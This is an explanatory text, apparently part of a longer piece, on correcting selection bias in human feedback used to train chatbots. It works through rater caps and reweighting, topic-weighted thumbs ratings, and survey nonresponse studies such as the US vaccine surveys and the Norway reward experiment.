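In the earlier example based on Anthropic's 2022 pool, 40% of the prolific raters' labels and 60% of the others' favored a certain style of answer. Suppose 15 prolific raters supply 400 labels each and 15 others supply 100 each.

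| Method | Labels used from prolific raters | Labels used from the others | Support for the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6,000 | 1,500 | 44% |
| Cap of 200 labels per rater | 3,000 | 1,500 | 46.7% |
| Cap of 100 labels per rater | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |

The cap of 100 gives every rater equal influence but discards 4,500 of the 7,500 labels. The developer could instead keep all 7,500 and count each label from a prolific rater as a quarter of a label. Support would again be 50%, and if the labels were independent, the result would be as precise as one from 4,800 equally weighted labels, compared with 3,000 under the cap. But one person's labels tend to reflect the same tastes, so keeping the extra labels would probably add less precision than this.

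Caps equalise influence within the pool, but the pool itself may not resemble the target population. Reweighting groups deals with that problem. In the earlier two-group example, 300 of the 6,000 people in group A and 400 of the 4,000 in group B took part, so each participant from A stands for 20 people and each participant from B for 10. With 210 participants from A and 100 from B preferring X, the weighted total is

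(210 × 20 + 100 × 10) ÷ 10,000 = 52%.

This is the true share, whereas the unweighted labels gave 44.3%. A developer can apply the same weights when fitting a reward model, so that each label from A counts twice as much as one from B. X would then lead by 0.08 instead of trailing by 0.23.

Weighting makes the total noisier. The usual measure is the effective number of answers, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 625, so the 700 answers lose little precision. If only 20 of them came from group A, each of those 20 would have to stand for 300 people. The effective number would fall to about 55, and the margin of error would grow from about 4 points to 13. Weighting also can't represent a group with nobody in the pool. For example, none of the regular Anthropic raters who answered its survey were aged 55 or over.

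The correction is exact in this example only because participants hold the same views as the rest of their group. Suppose instead that 85% of the participants from group A preferred X, although the figure for the whole group was 70%. The unweighted share would be 50.7%, close to the true 52%, but the weighted share would be 61%, because weighting would remove only one of two errors that had nearly cancelled out.

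Reweighting also requires personal information. Some raters may not want to share their politics or religion, and in a pool of 30, someone's age, gender and country may be enough to identify them. An employer that can trace labels to raters can also drop those who disagree with it, and raters who know this may choose the answers they think it wants. An outside firm could keep the names and send the developer only a code and a weight for each rater. The developer could still use caps and reweighting, but raters would have to trust the firm.

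### Thumbs feedback grouped by topic

A chatbot's developer may know little about its users' ages or politics, but it has a record of what they asked, even in unrated conversations. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), both of Cisco, use this record to correct thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The method first groups conversations with similar text into topics. It then estimates the share of good answers in each topic and averages these shares, weighting each topic by how often people ask about it rather than how often they rate it. Suppose a chatbot has 9,000 conversations about cooking, where 90% of answers are good, and 1,000 about coding, where 50% are good. If users rate 1% of the cooking answers and 10% of the coding answers, there will be 90 ratings for cooking and 100 for coding, and only 69% of the ratings will be positive. Weighting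 the topics by their true frequency gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, the actual share of good answers.

This simple version works only if pleased and displeased users of the same topic are equally likely to click. If displeased users click more often, the ratings alone are not enough to determine how good the answers are. Suppose one topic has 1,000 conversations, 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The figures in each row of the table would produce exactly those clicks.

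| Good answers | Pleased users who click | Displeased users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 10% |

The chatbot could be poor, or it could be good and have a few users who are eager to complain. More clicks would not settle the matter, because the developer observes two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, and has three unknowns. If κ is how many times as likely a displeased user is to click as a pleased one, then

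good answers ÷ bad answers = κ × thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down.

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore use outside knowledge about how people click. Their main model assumes that κ is most likely between about 1.4 and 4.6, and that the share of pleased users who click is most likely between 4 and 11%. It makes no such assumption about the quality of the answers. For topics with few ratings, it also uses information from the other topics.

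They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI answers scored by GPT-4. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% did. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated some topics more than others and, in most runs, clicked more often when displeased. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Highest κ in any topic | Simple average of the ratings | Weighted by topic | Weighted by topic, with outside knowledge |
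|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the simple average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in its detailed results start at 2.5 points. When κ was as high as 10, all four models that lacked the outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. In 50 repeats of that simulation, the main model's 95% range always included the true value, but the range was typically 40 points wide.

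In the first row, displeased users were no more likely to click than pleased ones. The main model assumed they were more likely to, and its estimate was much worse than the simple average. Its success in the other rows depended on assumptions that roughly matched the simulated users.

Real developers would need a source for these assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest starting from the overall click counts and setting κ to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which is correct if half of all answers are good. But with that ratio, the formula always gives equal numbers of good and bad answers. Suppose 90% of answers are good, and 1% of pleased users and 3% of displeased users click. In 1,000 conversations there would be nine thumbs-up and three thumbs-down, so 75% of ratings would be positive. The correct κ of 3 gives the true 90%, but the suggested ratio gives 50%, which is less accurate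 than the uncorrected 75%.

Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their assumed ranges are wide enough to allow for such errors. The test is weak evidence for this because the true value, 62.5%, was fairly close to 50%. With κ as high as 10, the main model's estimate was 54.8%, and it was too low in 45 of the 50 repeats.

The simulated conditions were also easier than real ones in some ways. Every click agreed with GPT-4's score, which the researchers treated as the truth. About 17% of answers received a rating when κ was as high as 10, compared with 0.6% among Google's programmers. The researchers also dropped nearly half of the answers because they did not fit clearly into any topic.

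A developer could avoid most of these assumptions by asking people to judge a random sample of conversations, which Morandi and Viswanathan recommend as a check. With 200 conversations, the margin of error would be about 7 points, similar to the main model's error in the simulation. The judges might not know what each user wanted, but their verdicts would not depend on which users clicked.

### Very large surveys with the wrong answer

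Researchers can sometimes check a reweighted survey against a reliable count. In early 2021, several US surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected records of the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of these surveys with the official count.

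| Survey | Typical number of answers | How it found people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations on Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. All three surveys had already reweighted their answers. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not education, so people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. Adding education would probably not have been enough, because Household Pulse weighted by both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. Its heavy weighting also reduced the precision of 75,000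 answers to that of about 16,000.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Axios–Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members without internet at home. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of Axios–Ipsos data by age and gender alone, its estimate of vaccination was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high. Neither of the large surveys weighted by political party or by whether people lived in rural areas, though both are related to vaccination. US Census agencies cannot ask about political preference. Small surveys were not necessarily accurate, however, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official count.

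### People who answer only after several attempts

Most surveys have no official count to check against, but they may record how hard it was to reach each person. In *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, Heffetz and Reeves (2016) used such records from three large US government surveys. They compared people who answered at the first attempt with those who needed at least three visits for the employment survey, seven calls for the health survey or five contacts for the spending survey.

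| Measure | Easiest to reach | Hardest to reach | Gap | Gap after adjusting for demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 63.0% | 72.3% | +9.3 points | +4.9 points |
| Unemployment rate | 8.1% | 6.7% | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| Obesity rate | 29.4% | 27.1% | −2.3 points | −3.1 points |
| Household spending per quarter | $8,225 | $9,990 | +$1,765 | +$465 |

Adjusting for age, sex, education, race and other characteristics removed about half of the first gap and three-quarters of the spending gap. It did not reduce the unemployment gap, and it widened the obesity gap. Adjusting for the same characteristics can therefore work well for one question and fail for another in the same survey.

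The people who were hardest to reach did eventually answer, so they may differ from those who never did. Heffetz and Reeves cite two earlier studies that had records for both groups. The trend continued among people who never answered in one study, but mostly did not in the other. The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure, since the employment survey counted visits but not phone calls.

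Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, argues that weighting cannot correct for unmeasured characteristics, and that researchers should design surveys to detect their effects. One way is to make participation more attractive to a randomly chosen group.

### Randomised payments in Norway

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studies a survey that Norway's statistics agency ran during the first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020. The agency drew a random sample of adults and invited about 9,200 of them to answer online. Some people got no reward for answering, while others had a 1, 5, 7 or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The researchers could see official employment and earnings records for everyone invited, including people who did not answer.

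Participation rose from 45.7% with no reward to about 51.6% with the two best chances of winning, but the total became less accurate for several measures. Before the lockdown, the average adult earned $3,096 a month. Participants offered no reward earned $570 more than this average, and those with the best offers earned $930 more.

The experiment also provides an estimate of how many of the people drawn in by the reward had applied for unemployment benefits. Of every 1,000 people invited without a reward, 457 answered, and 7.5% of those (about 34) had applied. With the best offers, 516 answered, and 10.4% (about 54) had applied. The reward brought in 59 more people, of whom about 20, or one in three, had applied. Dutz and colleagues calculate 32%, with an uncertainty range of about 9% to 54% because the group is small.

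The people drawn in did not clearly differ from the other participants in age, gender, immigration status or schooling, so weighting by these characteristics could not correct for them and often increased the error. The true share of adults who had lost their jobs was 9.1%. Among people given the best offers, the unweighted answers overstated this share by 2.1 points and the weighted answers by 4.6.

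The reward does not seem to have changed what people said. Answers about benefit applications matched official records 98% of the time, and that rate hardly varied with the reward.

People who answered only after a late reminder earned about $500 a month less than those who had answered earlier without a reward, while those who answered because of the reward appeared to earn much more. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people had seen the invitation but thought the reward too small, while others had never noticed the invitation. Two standard models that treat all of these people as one group estimated employment before the lockdown at 77% and 83%, when it was 57%.

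Dutz and colleagues built a model that separates the two groups. They had to assume what share of people never saw the invitation, and set it at 40% on the advice of the agency's survey staff. For average earnings after the lockdown, the model gave a range of $2,342 to $3,546, which includes the true $2,981. For earnings before the lockdown, its lowest estimate was over $1,000 too high.

### A randomised test for raters

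A developer could run a similar experiment by inviting a random sample of its users to judge the same 20 pairs of answers. It would randomly offer half of them $5 and the other half $15, so the two groups should have the same opinions on average before anyone accepts. The results for one pair might look like this.

| | Offered $5 | Offered $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
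| Take part | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Prefer X | 1,200 (60%) | 1,680 (56%) | 480 (48%) |

If everyone who would accept $5 would also accept $15, the higher offer drew in 1,000 more people, 48% of whom prefer X. The developer would learn that participation is related to opinion just by recording which offer each rater accepted, without having to know anyone's age or politics. But the test needs many invitations. Even with 10,000 in each half, the margin of error around the 48% is about 7 points either way.

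Higher pay might also make people judge more carefully, and no official records of their true preferences exist to check this against. To test for this, the developer could give some people who had accepted $5 a surprise raise to $15 before they started. Any difference between their labels and those of people who stayed at $5 would come from the pay itself, because both groups had agreed to take part for the same amount.

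To test whether the prospect of a long task keeps away people with particular views, the developer could randomly invite people to judge either 10 or 60 pairs at the same hourly rate. Everyone would see the same 10 pairs first, and the developer would compare only those labels so that fatigue from the longer task doesn't affect the result.

The developer should also choose whom to invite instead of leaving this to a recruitment firm. Figueiredo Walter and Moneke (2025) found in *Endogenous Sample Selection* that survey interviewers tend to leave out people who take more effort to interview. A firm paid per rater would have a similar reason to skip people who reply slowly.

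Getting the same labels from both offers would be reassuring but not conclusive. In Norway, rewards and reminders brought in people who differed from the earlier participants in opposite directions, so a developer should randomise reminders as well. If the labels differed, the developer still could not assume that the better-paid group was more representative of everyone invited. In the example, 7,000 of the 10,000 people offered $15 did not take part. Without assumptions about their opinions, the results show only that between 17% and 87% of the people invited prefer X.
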